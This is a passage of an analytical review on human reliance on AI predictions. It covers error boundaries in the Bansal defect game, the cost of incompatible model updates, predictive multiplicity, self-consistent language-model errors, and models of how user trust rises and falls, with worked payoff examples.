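The rule has larger consequences when users know more about the model than its reported confidence. To study this, Bansal and colleagues built a game in 2019 in which players decide whether objects are defective. A player who accepts the AI's recommendation gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. A player who does the task herself always gets the right answer but earns nothing. These payoffs match the rule with a = 1, β = 4 and λ = 1, where one unit is 4 cents, so players should accept a recommendation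 if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

The calculations below use these payoffs but don't come from the papers on the game. They assume that the payoffs never change, that the user's own answer is always right, and that she always has time to work it out.

Suppose the model is 80% accurate and all its errors fall in a known fifth of cases, such as blue squares. The user handles the blue squares herself and accepts the rest. In 100 cases she accepts 80 correct answers and earns $3.20.

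Now suppose the model is still 80% accurate but the user can't tell its errors from its right answers. If she accepts everything, she breaks even, gaining $3.20 from the 80 right answers and losing $3.20 on the 20 wrong ones. She also earns nothing if she accepts none of them. A model with scattered errors would have to be 96% accurate to earn her as much as the 80% accurate model with errors in a known place.

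Most real models fall between these extremes. If the model makes 10 of its 20 errors on blue squares and scatters the other 10, the user still does the blue squares herself. The model gets 70 of the remaining 80 cases right and 10 wrong, so she earns $1.20.

The general reason is that the value of a case is a convex function of the model's reliability. Let q be the chance that the model is right on a case, given everything the user can see and has learned. Because she can always do the task herself, the case is worth

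v(q) = max(0, 0.20q − 0.16) dollars

This function is zero up to q = 80% and then rises in a straight line to 4 cents at q = 100%. Because it is convex, replacing each case's q with the average can lower the total value but never raise it (Jensen's inequality). If 80 cases have q = 100% and 20 have q = 0%, they are worth 3.2 cents each on average. If all 100 have q = 80%, they are worth nothing, because the user can no longer tell which predictions to decline.

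The loss occurs only if averaging mixes cases from both sides of the threshold. If the model is 90% reliable on half of the cases and 100% reliable on the other half, the user accepts every prediction and earns the same as she would if the model were 95% reliable on all of them.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about whether people should adopt AI tools. He treats tasks as points on a line. The model has the correct answer at some points and estimates the answers in between, with the largest expected error in the middle of wide gaps. Using the model on a task is worth one unit minus a penalty for expected error, and not using it is worth zero. A user who can't tell the safe tasks from the risky ones has to use the model for all of them or none, while a user who can tell uses it only where its value is positive. When the first user would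 just break even, the second gains about 0.34 units per task under Gans's formula, about a third of what a flawless model would be worth.

He also finds that improving the model has no value for the first user until the model reaches her break-even point. The same is true in the game, where raising accuracy from 60% to 80% earns the player nothing if errors are scattered.

Whether errors look scattered depends on what the user can see. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an error boundary stochastic if no description cleanly separates the errors from the right answers. They note that this can happen because the model has information the user lacks. A readmission model's errors might all involve one laboratory result, but they will look random to a doctor who never sees that result.

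Instability can have the same effect. Suppose cases fall into five equal groups, and each night's retraining leaves the model wrong on one group chosen at random. Its accuracy is 80% every day, but yesterday's errors don't tell the user which group it will get wrong today. Unless she learns outcomes quickly enough to find that group, q is 80% for every group and the model is worth nothing to her. A stable model would let her earn $3.20 per 100 cases.

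This is a strong argument for stability, but it also shows stability's limits as a goal. If a model's errors are scattered, keeping every prediction the same helps the user only if the same cases come back. A developer might help her more by concentrating the errors in a group of cases she can recognize, even if this changes many predictions.

### What an update costs

Now suppose the developer replaces the 80% accurate model with one that is 85% accurate, and all of the new model's errors are on cases that the old one got right. The user doesn't know this, so she accepts predictions on the same 80 cases as before, but 15 of them are now wrong. She gains $2.60 from the other 65 and loses $2.40 on the 15, which leaves 20 cents. Once she has learned where the new errors are, she accepts the 85 correct predictions and earns $3.40.

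If the update had been compatible, its 15 errors would all have been among the old model's 20. She would still have earned $3.20 with her old habits, and $3.40 once she discovered the five cases per hundred that the update fixed.

| Earnings per 100 cases | Before the update | After it, with old habits | Once relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only in new places | $3.20 | $0.20 | $3.40 |
| Errors only in old places | $3.20 | $3.20 | $3.40 |

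Compared with keeping the old model, the incompatible update costs the user 3 cents per case until she adjusts, then earns her an extra 0.2 cents per case. If she needs L cases to relearn, she falls 3L cents behind and needs another 15L cases to recover. With L = 50, she is $1.50 behind and needs another 750 cases. A doctor who uses the model for 20 patients a week would take 40 weeks to break even, including the time spent relearning. If the developer changed which cases the model gets wrong again after six months, the first update would never have paid for itself. In the 2019 experiment, players had only 75 rounds after the update, so by this arithmetic they would have had to relearn within about four rounds to come out ahead of players whose model never changed.

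The same calculation works for other updates. Suppose an update adds F new errors per 100 cases, all on predictions that the user accepts, and raises accuracy by G percentage points. If c is her acceptance threshold, recovery takes

F / (G(1 − c)) × L cases

In the example this is 15 / (5 × 0.2) = 15 times L. If only three of the new model's errors were in new places, it would be three times L. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the user keeps her old habits for L cases and then changes all of them at once. A user who adjusts gradually would lose less.

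L also depends on how the model presents its predictions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for decisions with two possible outcomes, a user can learn the best policy more efficiently if the model's confidence is perfectly aligned with her confidence in her own predictions. A developer who can't avoid changing which cases the model gets wrong might therefore reduce L by making the new errors easier to learn.

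In this example, the team loses $3.00 per 100 cases through over-reliance before the user loses any trust, so the acceptance-probability account leaves out this part of the cost.

An update that causes no negative flips can still reduce team utility if it makes the user too trusting. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is right wherever the first is, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may conclude that it can do all math, including single-variable calculus.

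Suppose the game's payoffs apply to 100 questions, 60 on arithmetic and 20 on each kind of calculus. A user who accepts only the first model's arithmetic answers earns $2.40. If she accepts every answer from the second model, she gains $3.20 from 80 right answers and loses $3.20 on 20 wrong ones. The update has a compatibility score of 100%, but her earnings fall to zero until she finds out where the new model fails.

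Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 judgments on how seeing a model answer one question changes what people expect on another. They used these to predict people's beliefs about eight language models from 2023 or earlier. When wrong answers counted no more than right ones, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on how much people believe in wrong answers, and the scores correspond to an average belief of about 62% in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's. GPT-4 lost its advantage, but the difference is too small to show that stronger models are more dangerous.

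Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but Kelly and colleagues found inconsistency on easy questions, which suggests that users who see a model answer one question correctly can still overestimate how well it will answer others.

### When losing trust costs the team

Team utility can also show when a fall in acceptance is harmful. Let T(x) be the acceptance probability on case x, and let q(x) be the chance that the prediction is right. With probability T(x) the team gets the value of accepting, and otherwise it gets the value of solving the case. Writing c for the threshold a − λ/(1 + β), the expected utility of the case is

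U(x) = (value of solving) + (1 + β) × T(x) × (q(x) − c)

In the game, this is 0.20 × T(x) × (q(x) − 0.80) dollars. Bansal and colleagues' formula includes an acceptance probability, but they set it to one above the threshold and zero below it. They suggest that a lower number could represent a user who doesn't always follow the rule. Adam and colleagues' definition lets the probability vary from case to case, but neither paper puts that varying probability into the formula or uses it to judge a loss of trust.

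If T(x) falls, the team loses utility only where q(x) is above the threshold. Where q(x) is below it, the team gains utility, because the user accepts fewer predictions that do more harm than good. At the threshold, utility stays the same.

After the incompatible update, the 80 predictions the user accepts are right 81% of the time on average, barely above her threshold. If she notices that something is wrong but not where, and stops accepting any predictions, she earns only 20 cents less per 100 cases. If she stops accepting just the 15 that are wrong, her earnings rise from 20 cents to $2.60. She loses much more later, $3.40 per 100 cases, if she still refuses everything when she could have learned where the new errors are.

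Overall acceptance can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a team works. Averaged over many cases, earnings in the game are

0.20 × [average T × (average q − 0.80) + covariance of T and q]

The covariance measures how strongly the user's acceptance rises with the model's reliability. For an 80% accurate model, the first term is zero however often she accepts, so her earnings depend on which predictions she accepts. She earns nothing on average if she accepts 80% of predictions at random, but $3.20 per 100 cases if she accepts only the 80% that are correct.

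Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction in experimental data. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. They compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best possible cases. The gap between the two is her loss from accepting the wrong predictions. The loss from relying on the AI too much or too little is the amount the ideal decision-maker would gain by changing how often to follow it.

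Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to the 2021 experiment on explanations led by Bansal, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. The main estimate of ideal performance is an upper bound, which can exaggerate the second loss, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports their conclusions.

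The formula above leaves out the effort of rejecting a prediction. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, study experts who make their own judgment before they see the AI's. When the two conflict, the expert has to spend time reconciling them, whether or not she changes her mind. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80% of the disagreements. Accepting its advice then prevents 0.6 mistakes per disagreement on average. If she accepts half of the time, the advice prevents 0.3 mistakes per disagreement. If she accepts 10% of the time, it prevents 0.06, which doesn't justify the effort if reconciling each disagreement is as bad as making 0.1 mistakes.

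A fall in trust can therefore cause good advice to lower the team's utility. Wolczynski and colleagues propose that the AI stay silent when it expects its advice to have this effect. They also conclude that a model with lower overall accuracy can be the better adviser if it does well on cases the expert finds difficult. They tested their method mainly in simulations, so it is less certain how real experts would respond.

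### If the assumptions don't hold

The worked example's figures depend on its assumptions, some of which change the balance between an update's costs and benefits. If the user's own answers are right only 90% of the time, she loses an average of 2 cents on each case she solves herself, and her threshold falls to 70%. Every extra prediction she can safely accept is then worth 6 cents instead of 4. This makes the improvement in accuracy worth more, so she recovers from the same incompatible update in 10L cases instead of 15L. But losing trust in good predictions also costs her more, because solving cases herself is a worse alternative than before.

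Time pressure also makes distrust more harmful. If a busy day doubles the cost of solving a case, a user who is always right should lower her threshold for accepting the model's predictions from 80% to 60%. Refusing a prediction that is certain to be right then costs her 8 cents instead of 4.

The accept-or-solve choice is also a simplification. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker can choose how much effort to spend on verifying the AI's output, and more effort catches more errors. The paper also considers an institution that has more at stake than the worker and counts only part of her effort, so the two can want different thresholds for accepting the output. Suppose the worker is always right when she solves a case herself. If she loses four units from a mistake and one from the work of solving, she accepts predictions that are at least 80% reliable. A hospital that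 loses nine units from a mistake and counts only half of her effort would want her to accept only those that are at least 95% reliable. If she accepts fewer predictions that are 90% reliable, she is worse off and the hospital is better off, so whether instability has harmed the team depends on whose utility the developer counts.

Workers may also have reasons to reject predictions they believe. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) analyzes a worker whose evaluators can see when she relies on AI and mark her down for it. If the AI is 85% accurate and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, she ignores its advice whenever she is more than 75% confident in her own answer. When her confidence is between 75% and 85%, following the AI would make her more accurate. Greater stability wouldn't change her decision in these cases, because she already believes the model is more likely to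 be right than she is.

The rule also requires a good estimate of q. The model's reported confidence may not provide one, even if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that even a rational user with perfectly calibrated confidence scores may be unable to find the best policy. For example, a doctor who examines a patient may have information that the model lacks. Predictions made with 80% confidence could be right 95% of the time when she has no strong view and 40% of the time when she is sure of the opposite, but the reported confidence is the same in both cases. She would need to learn from experience how the model's reliability varies with her own judgment, and an update can make that knowledge out of date even if the new model is just as well calibrated.

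## The case for showing users where predictions are unstable

To decide whether to accept a prediction, a user needs to know how likely it is to be right, and the model's reported confidence can mislead her. Retraining the model can also help her judge this. Suppose a hospital trains two copies of its readmission model on the same records, changing only the random seed, and the copies are equally accurate. They agree on most patients, but for one man the first copy predicts readmission and the second doesn't. Because this disagreement is due to chance, the records only weakly support either prediction.

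Some researchers conclude that a doctor using a model should be told when its prediction is unstable. If the hospital deploys only one copy of the model, she sees a firm prediction with no sign of doubt. A developer can keep the prediction the same by fixing the random seed or training each new version to imitate the last, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

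Predictive multiplicity occurs when models perform equally well overall but give conflicting predictions on individual cases. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes it from uncertainty. Multiplicity concerns only models good enough for a developer to deploy, whereas uncertainty also includes chance in the outcome itself. If half the patients with a certain record return to the hospital, every good model may estimate their risk at 50%. The models then agree, although nobody can tell which patients will return.

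Disagreement can still help a user find errors. Zhou and colleagues' results on the two-option questions in COPA imply that when two copies of RoBERTa agreed, their answer was right 84% of the time. When they disagreed, exactly one was right, so a user who saw only one copy's answer had a 50% chance of seeing the right one. A user who knew only that the model was 73% accurate could not have told which answers were less reliable.

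For some sets of models, the rate at which two copies disagree equals the expected error rate. Suppose a share s of the copies predict readmission for each patient in a group, and the same share of those patients return. A randomly chosen copy is wrong if it predicts readmission and the patient does not return, or the reverse, which has probability s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s). Two randomly chosen copies disagree with the same probability. If s is 0.7, both probabilities are 42%. The equality depends on the copies' votes being calibrated in this way. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks tend to meet this condition approximately.

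Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of several medical image classifiers, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. Copies of one type of network gave conflicting predictions on 1.2% of blood-cell images, while copies of another type conflicted on 50% of breast ultrasounds, for which there were only 546 training images. An image counted as a conflict if even one of the 50 copies differed from the rest, so a doctor who switched from one copy to another would see the prediction change on far fewer than 50% of the ultrasounds.

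### Which predictions will change next

A developer can also use multiplicity to prepare for an update. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* tests a simple procedure on data about income, credit and mortgages. The developer trains several copies of the current model with different seeds and flags every case where they disagree. After the update, the developer checks how many of the changed predictions were flagged beforehand.

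In the small updates, the old model had trained on a random 95% of the full dataset and the new one trained on all of it. Between 73% and 91% of the predictions that changed had a flag. On the income data, for example, 4.7% of a standard neural network's predictions had flags, and the update changed 2.8% of all predictions. The flags caught 73% of those changes, whereas flags placed at random would have caught about 5%. But more than half of the flagged predictions did not change.

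When the update doubled the training data, the flags caught fewer of the changed predictions, between 44% and 67%. This range leaves out the 68% reported for mortgages, which can't be right because the flagged set was only half as large as the set of changed predictions. The drop makes sense because copies of the model trained on the old data can show where that data leaves predictions uncertain, but not how the new data will change them. A hospital could use the flags to warn doctors about particular patients before a routine retraining, but would need other checks before a major one.

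### Risk estimates for heart-attack patients

Many medical models give a risk rather than a yes-or-no answer, so a prediction can change a great deal without changing the decision. In March 2026, Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, proposed separate measures for the two kinds of change. They retrain a model 100 times and collect each patient's 100 risk estimates. The first measure is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of them:

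width = 97.5th percentile − 2.5th percentile

The second is the flip rate, the share of pairs of models that disagree about whether the patient's risk is above the threshold for treatment. If 90 models put her risk above the threshold and 10 put it below, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 18%.

Miller and Blume compared logistic regression with neural networks that performed about as well overall. They began with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. The table gives the average width, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

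| What changed between trainings | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of 500 patients | 26.0 | 49.1 |
| New sample of 5,000 patients | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| Seed only, same 500 patients | 0 | 13.7 |
| Seed only, same 5,000 patients | 0 | 9.3 |

The abstract describes the effect of the seed as comparable to that of resampling the data. That is fair with 5,000 patients, but with 500 the seed produces a much smaller spread than resampling does. For logistic regression, the spread across seeds is zero because this version has no randomness in its training. A hospital could retrain it repeatedly on the same 500 patients and get identical estimates, but a different 500 patients could still have moved an estimate by 26 points. A developer who tested only the seed would miss that uncertainty.

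The simulation favored logistic regression because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic model. But the neural networks' estimates also varied more on real data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments. About 7% of the patients died within 30 days, and the threshold for treatment was also about 7%. The models had similar accuracy, but accuracy is a weak measure here because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 93% of the time. They also had similar cross-entropy, which is more informative because it measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes.

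In GUSTO-I, the models' estimates for the same high-risk patient varied widely, but well away from the treatment threshold. A patient whose estimates ran from 20% to 40% would qualify for treatment under every model, so her flip rate would be zero. Miller and Blume argue that such variation can still undermine a clinician's confidence in the model, although they didn't study any clinicians. A doctor who also used the estimate to decide who gets an intensive-care bed would have good reason to want the range, but it would distract a doctor who used the estimate only to decide on treatment.

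Where models disagree therefore matters as much as how often they disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this point about predictions of reoffending. It adds that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because good models' predictions can overlap heavily. Disagreement near the threshold could also guide a policy, such as giving the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

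Even disagreement that crosses a threshold may not affect the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment at a selective American university with two similarly accurate models. The models put 73% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. When the scores differed, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

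Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected, but the data don't quite establish this. They are also compatible with an effect of about one point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in. But the officers also read essays and recommendation letters. When the score is one consideration among many, hidden instability should do less harm, so showing it would also do less good.

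### Errors that stay the same

Users who learn to doubt unstable predictions can easily mistake stable ones for correct ones. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten copies that made a prediction only if all of them agreed. The groups' predictions were more often right, but they made none for some patients. On chest X-rays, the copies also agreed on some wrong diagnoses, and comparing them could not have exposed these errors.

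Language models have the same problem when a user repeats a question to check an answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models from 2024 each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. They tested a common detector that treats an answer as doubtful if repeated answers vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector scored a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88% of the time if the error varied, but only 46% of the time if it was self-consistent, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones.

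Newer models that reason before they answer make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. He had each size answer every problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On hard multiple-choice science questions, turning reasoning on raised that chance from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. Althoubi could repeat nine of them using only problems that the model had got wrong at least twice in each setting, and it rose in all nine.

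Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most answers were wrong from 37% to 14%, so users are better off overall, but asking again is less likely to reveal the errors that remain. Comparing answers from different developers' models may work better. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

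Using more models can help a check for instability catch more errors. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (September 2026) simulated a system that sends inconsistent predictions to a human expert. They scored consistency by combining how decisively a group of models favors one answer with how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. They tested the score with copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The system failed to send the expert about 40% of the wrong predictions with one copy, about 25% with three and about 15% with 100.

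Banerjee and colleagues let the system send the expert a share of cases equal to the error rate plus 15 percentage points, or about a third of all cases in this test. They assumed that the expert would always be right. A hospital whose doctors can review only one patient in ten would catch fewer errors.

### When a fall in trust is a correction

Showing instability will probably make users accept fewer predictions, at least on the cases where they see it. Whether this is a loss depends on why they trusted the model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring the user's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. A doctor who trusts a model because its interface looks professional will still trust it after its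 accuracy drops, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

Artificial stability can fail the same test. Suppose the doctor trusts a model because it never contradicts itself. If the developer replaced it with a less accurate model that was just as consistent, she would trust the new model just as much. Developers who reduce visible changes in predictions without reducing errors may therefore gain trust that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

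Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A user can have this trust in a model that is right half the time if she knows which half. Distrust can be warranted too, and they consider it desirable when a model can't do what the user needs. If the doctor learns that copies of the model split evenly on ten of her patients and stops accepting those ten predictions, her acceptance rate falls even though the model has not become worse. She is correcting a mistaken belief, and the team benefits if those predictions were too unreliable to be worth accepting.

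An advocate of stability can accept all of this. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust always concerns a specific expectation, and a user may reasonably expect a new version to stay correct on the cases the old one got right. A negative flip breaks that expectation, so distrust on the affected cases is warranted. The dispute is about how the flip affects the user's trust in the model on other cases.

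### The reply from advocates of stability

A user who sees copies of a model disagree on one prediction may lose confidence in the whole system, including predictions on which every copy agrees. Lee and colleagues cite early experiments in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed the human alternative. Experiments that show people several conflicting outputs test this concern more directly, because seeing two models disagree is different from seeing one fail.

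Opinion research gives limited support to showing users where predictions are unstable. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) explained multiplicity to members of the public. They were more likely to say that outcomes might be unfair than that nobody should use the model. They wanted a human expert to decide the affected cases, and they considered it unfair to pick one good model without examining the alternatives. But people judging a described situation may react differently from a doctor who gets a warning during a shift.

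The warnings may also appear on cases that look easy to the user. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with groups of people who had labeled the same pictures. A single model's uncertainty correlated with disagreement among the people at only 0.24 to 0.55, and using disagreement between models improved the correlation modestly. A warning on an apparently easy case could be valuable, because the user wouldn't have checked it otherwise, but she might also mistake the warning for a malfunction.

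In the defect game, a user gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. Suppose copies of a model agree on 80 of 100 cases and are right on 76 of those, while the deployed copy is right on 12 of the other 20. A user who accepts every prediction earns $1.60. If warnings lead her to decline only the 20 disputed predictions, she earns $2.40. But if they also make her decline some of the 80 undisputed predictions at random, she still has to accept at least two thirds of the 80 to earn as much as she would without warnings.

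Reading a warning also takes time. Suppose the time she needs to check a stability score is worth one cent. If every prediction comes with a score, she uses $1.00 worth of time per 100 cases to gain 80 cents. If a warning appears only on the 20 disputed cases, she uses 20 cents' worth and comes out 60 cents ahead.

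## Do people learn where a model is right, or trust it as a whole?

After an error or a warning, a user may also doubt the model's other predictions. How far that doubt spreads depends on what she has been keeping track of. Adam and colleagues assume that she learns where the model is right, so her trust varies from case to case. Many mathematical models of trust instead represent her trust as a single level for the whole system, which rises and falls with its results. Experiments support parts of both ideas.

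### One tally or several

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust in a robot as a running tally of successes and failures. They use a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and takes its shape from two numbers. Successes add to α, failures add to β, and the expected level of trust is

trust = α / (α + β)

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) tested a model that uses a single score for trust on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model's typical error was 0.072. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also uses a single score, for trust in a robot that clears a table. Successes with a wine glass and a water bottle change the same score, but they can change it by different amounts.

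The same arithmetic can describe a user who keeps a separate tally for each kind of case. Suppose the doctor's tally for the whole readmission model is α = 18 and β = 2, so her trust is 90%. If she keeps separate tallies for elderly and younger patients, each is α = 9 and β = 1, which also gives 90%. For illustration, a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 5 to β. The model then makes one error, on an elderly patient.

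| Trust after the error | Elderly patients | Younger patients | Average, if half are elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tally | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Separate tallies | 60% | 90% | 75% |

With separate tallies, her trust falls further for elderly patients because she has less evidence about them alone. But the averages are so close that a developer who logged only overall acceptance could hardly tell the two doctors apart. Her trust also takes longer to recover with separate tallies. Either tally needs 45 successes to return to 90%, but with separate tallies all 45 must be on elderly patients, so she would need to see about 90 patients instead of 45.

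If she instead carried over only 30% of the failure's weight to her tally for younger patients, her trust there would fall to 78%.

A user who keeps a single tally of the model's successes and failures wouldn't treat negative flips differently from other errors. When the readmission model's accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, she sees fewer failures and trusts it more, even though all the errors now fall on elderly patients. The flips can lower a user's trust only if she has learned that the model used to be right on these patients, and her distrust can harm the team only if it spreads to patients on whom the model is still right. The claim that flips cause harmful distrust therefore holds only for users who learn how reliable the model is on each kind of case but let what they learn about one kind affect their trust on others.

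### Learning where an AI fails

The best-known evidence that people can learn an AI's error boundary comes from the defect game in *Beyond Accuracy*. Players either accept the AI's recommendation or get the right answer for no pay. Bansal and colleagues generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could score well only by learning when the AI was wrong.

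For each version of the game, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, leaving about 19 players. Dropping these workers probably makes people look like better learners than they are, since some of them may have tried and failed. The bias could be worst in the hardest versions, where even a careful player can score badly.

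The remaining players did learn. Bansal and colleagues measured regret, the gap between what players earned in a round and what they would have earned if they had known exactly when Marvin was wrong. Average regret shrank as the game went on.

Marvin was wrong on every small circle, and one player learned this in stages. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money by accepting its answers on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then worked out that color didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

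This player's lessons were too narrow, which is the opposite of losing trust in the whole system. Bansal and colleagues also describe lessons that are too broad, such as avoiding all small shapes when only small circles cause errors. One player can't show which mistake is more common.

Players earned more when Marvin's errors were easy to describe, for example when it failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. But when the number of features was fixed, players scored higher if a single description included more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

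### When the errors don't follow a clean rule

In the experiment that bears most directly on instability, Bansal and colleagues made the error boundary noisy. In the version without noise, Marvin was wrong on every object that fitted a description and right on all the others. In two noisier versions, it was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted and still right on the rest. In the last version, it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't.

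When the description covered all of Marvin's errors, the share of players who chose the best action rose over time. In the last version, it barely improved and stayed close to 50%. If the best action was judged by whether Marvin was actually right about that object, even a player who knew the description could have chosen it only 85% of the time, but that is still far above 50%.

These versions resemble the results of different updates. Suppose a model is wrong on all blue squares and nowhere else. An update that fixes 15% of those errors and adds no new ones leaves errors in a pattern like the one players could still learn. If the update also makes the model wrong on 15% of all other objects, the update's compatibility score is 85%, and the pattern is like the one players couldn't learn. Negative flips may therefore do lasting damage as well as cause bad decisions at first, because they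 can make the model's errors harder to learn.

The comparison has limits. Marvin's errors were noisy from the first round, so players had no earlier knowledge to lose. An update could also move the errors to a new, equally clean group, such as red circles, which users could learn. And 15% is a high rate of new errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash got only about 5% of its predecessor's right answers wrong, and the game didn't include noise that mild.

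The payoffs may also explain part of the result. Outside the described group, Marvin was right 85% of the time, barely above the 80% needed to break even. Accepting its answers there earned an average of 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents in the clean version. Some players may have understood the pattern and decided the gain wasn't worth the risk.

The biggest difference from a hospital is that players had no knowledge of their own to draw on. A doctor may catch an error because the prediction seems implausible, even if she knows nothing about the model's record. She also has an idea of which patients are hard to assess, which could help her learn faster where the model is unreliable, or mislead her if it is often wrong about patients she finds easy. Players also had only a few features to consider and got feedback after every choice, whereas a doctor reads a long record and may wait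 a month to learn whether a patient came back.

### How much one area affects another

Real users learn about systems that handle several kinds of task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) asked 203 Mechanical Turk workers to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and the score of another person or an AI. Two thirds then saw the actual scores. Each AI was about as accurate as a matching human on every topic, so participants had no reason to expect an AI's strengths to differ from a person's.

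Kelly and colleagues analyzed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They used perceived ability and perceived difficulty, and compared a model in which the AI had a single perceived ability with one in which it had a separate perceived ability for each topic. The separate-ability model predicted participants' later estimates better, so people did form beliefs about particular topics. The gain was modest, since the typical probability of participants' estimates was 18% under the separate-ability model and 16% under the single-ability model, compared with 8% for picking one of the 13 possible scores at random.

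But participants expected an AI's abilities to be much more alike across topics than a person's, even after they had seen its scores. For the less accurate AIs, average estimates fell on all four topics after the first round of feedback. These included math and video games, where participants had initially underestimated the AIs and should have raised their estimates. After four rounds, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

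Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to the next. In that experiment, 240 Americans used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. When participants ended one task with ten points more confidence in the AI, they began the next with about three points more.

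Some people may give high ratings to everything, although the analysis tried to allow for this. The random order provides better evidence. The AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted what people expected in the next, but not once the analysis included their own beliefs about the AI. Experience in one task therefore seems to affect expectations for the next through the beliefs people form about the AI.

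Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. If the same company built all three functions, a poor result in one is some evidence about the others. The doctor has even more reason to carry lessons over, because her elderly and younger patients get predictions from the same model for the same task.

The experiment also suggests that one error may matter less than the worked example implies. Participants said how much a single right or wrong answer would change their minds, and Biswas and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how much their beliefs should then have changed. The actual changes were about half as large. At that rate, and if successes and failures count equally, one failure would lower the doctor's trust from 90% to about 88% instead of 72%. Learning this slowly keeps her from overreacting to one error, but it also means she over-relies on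 the model for longer when an update adds errors.

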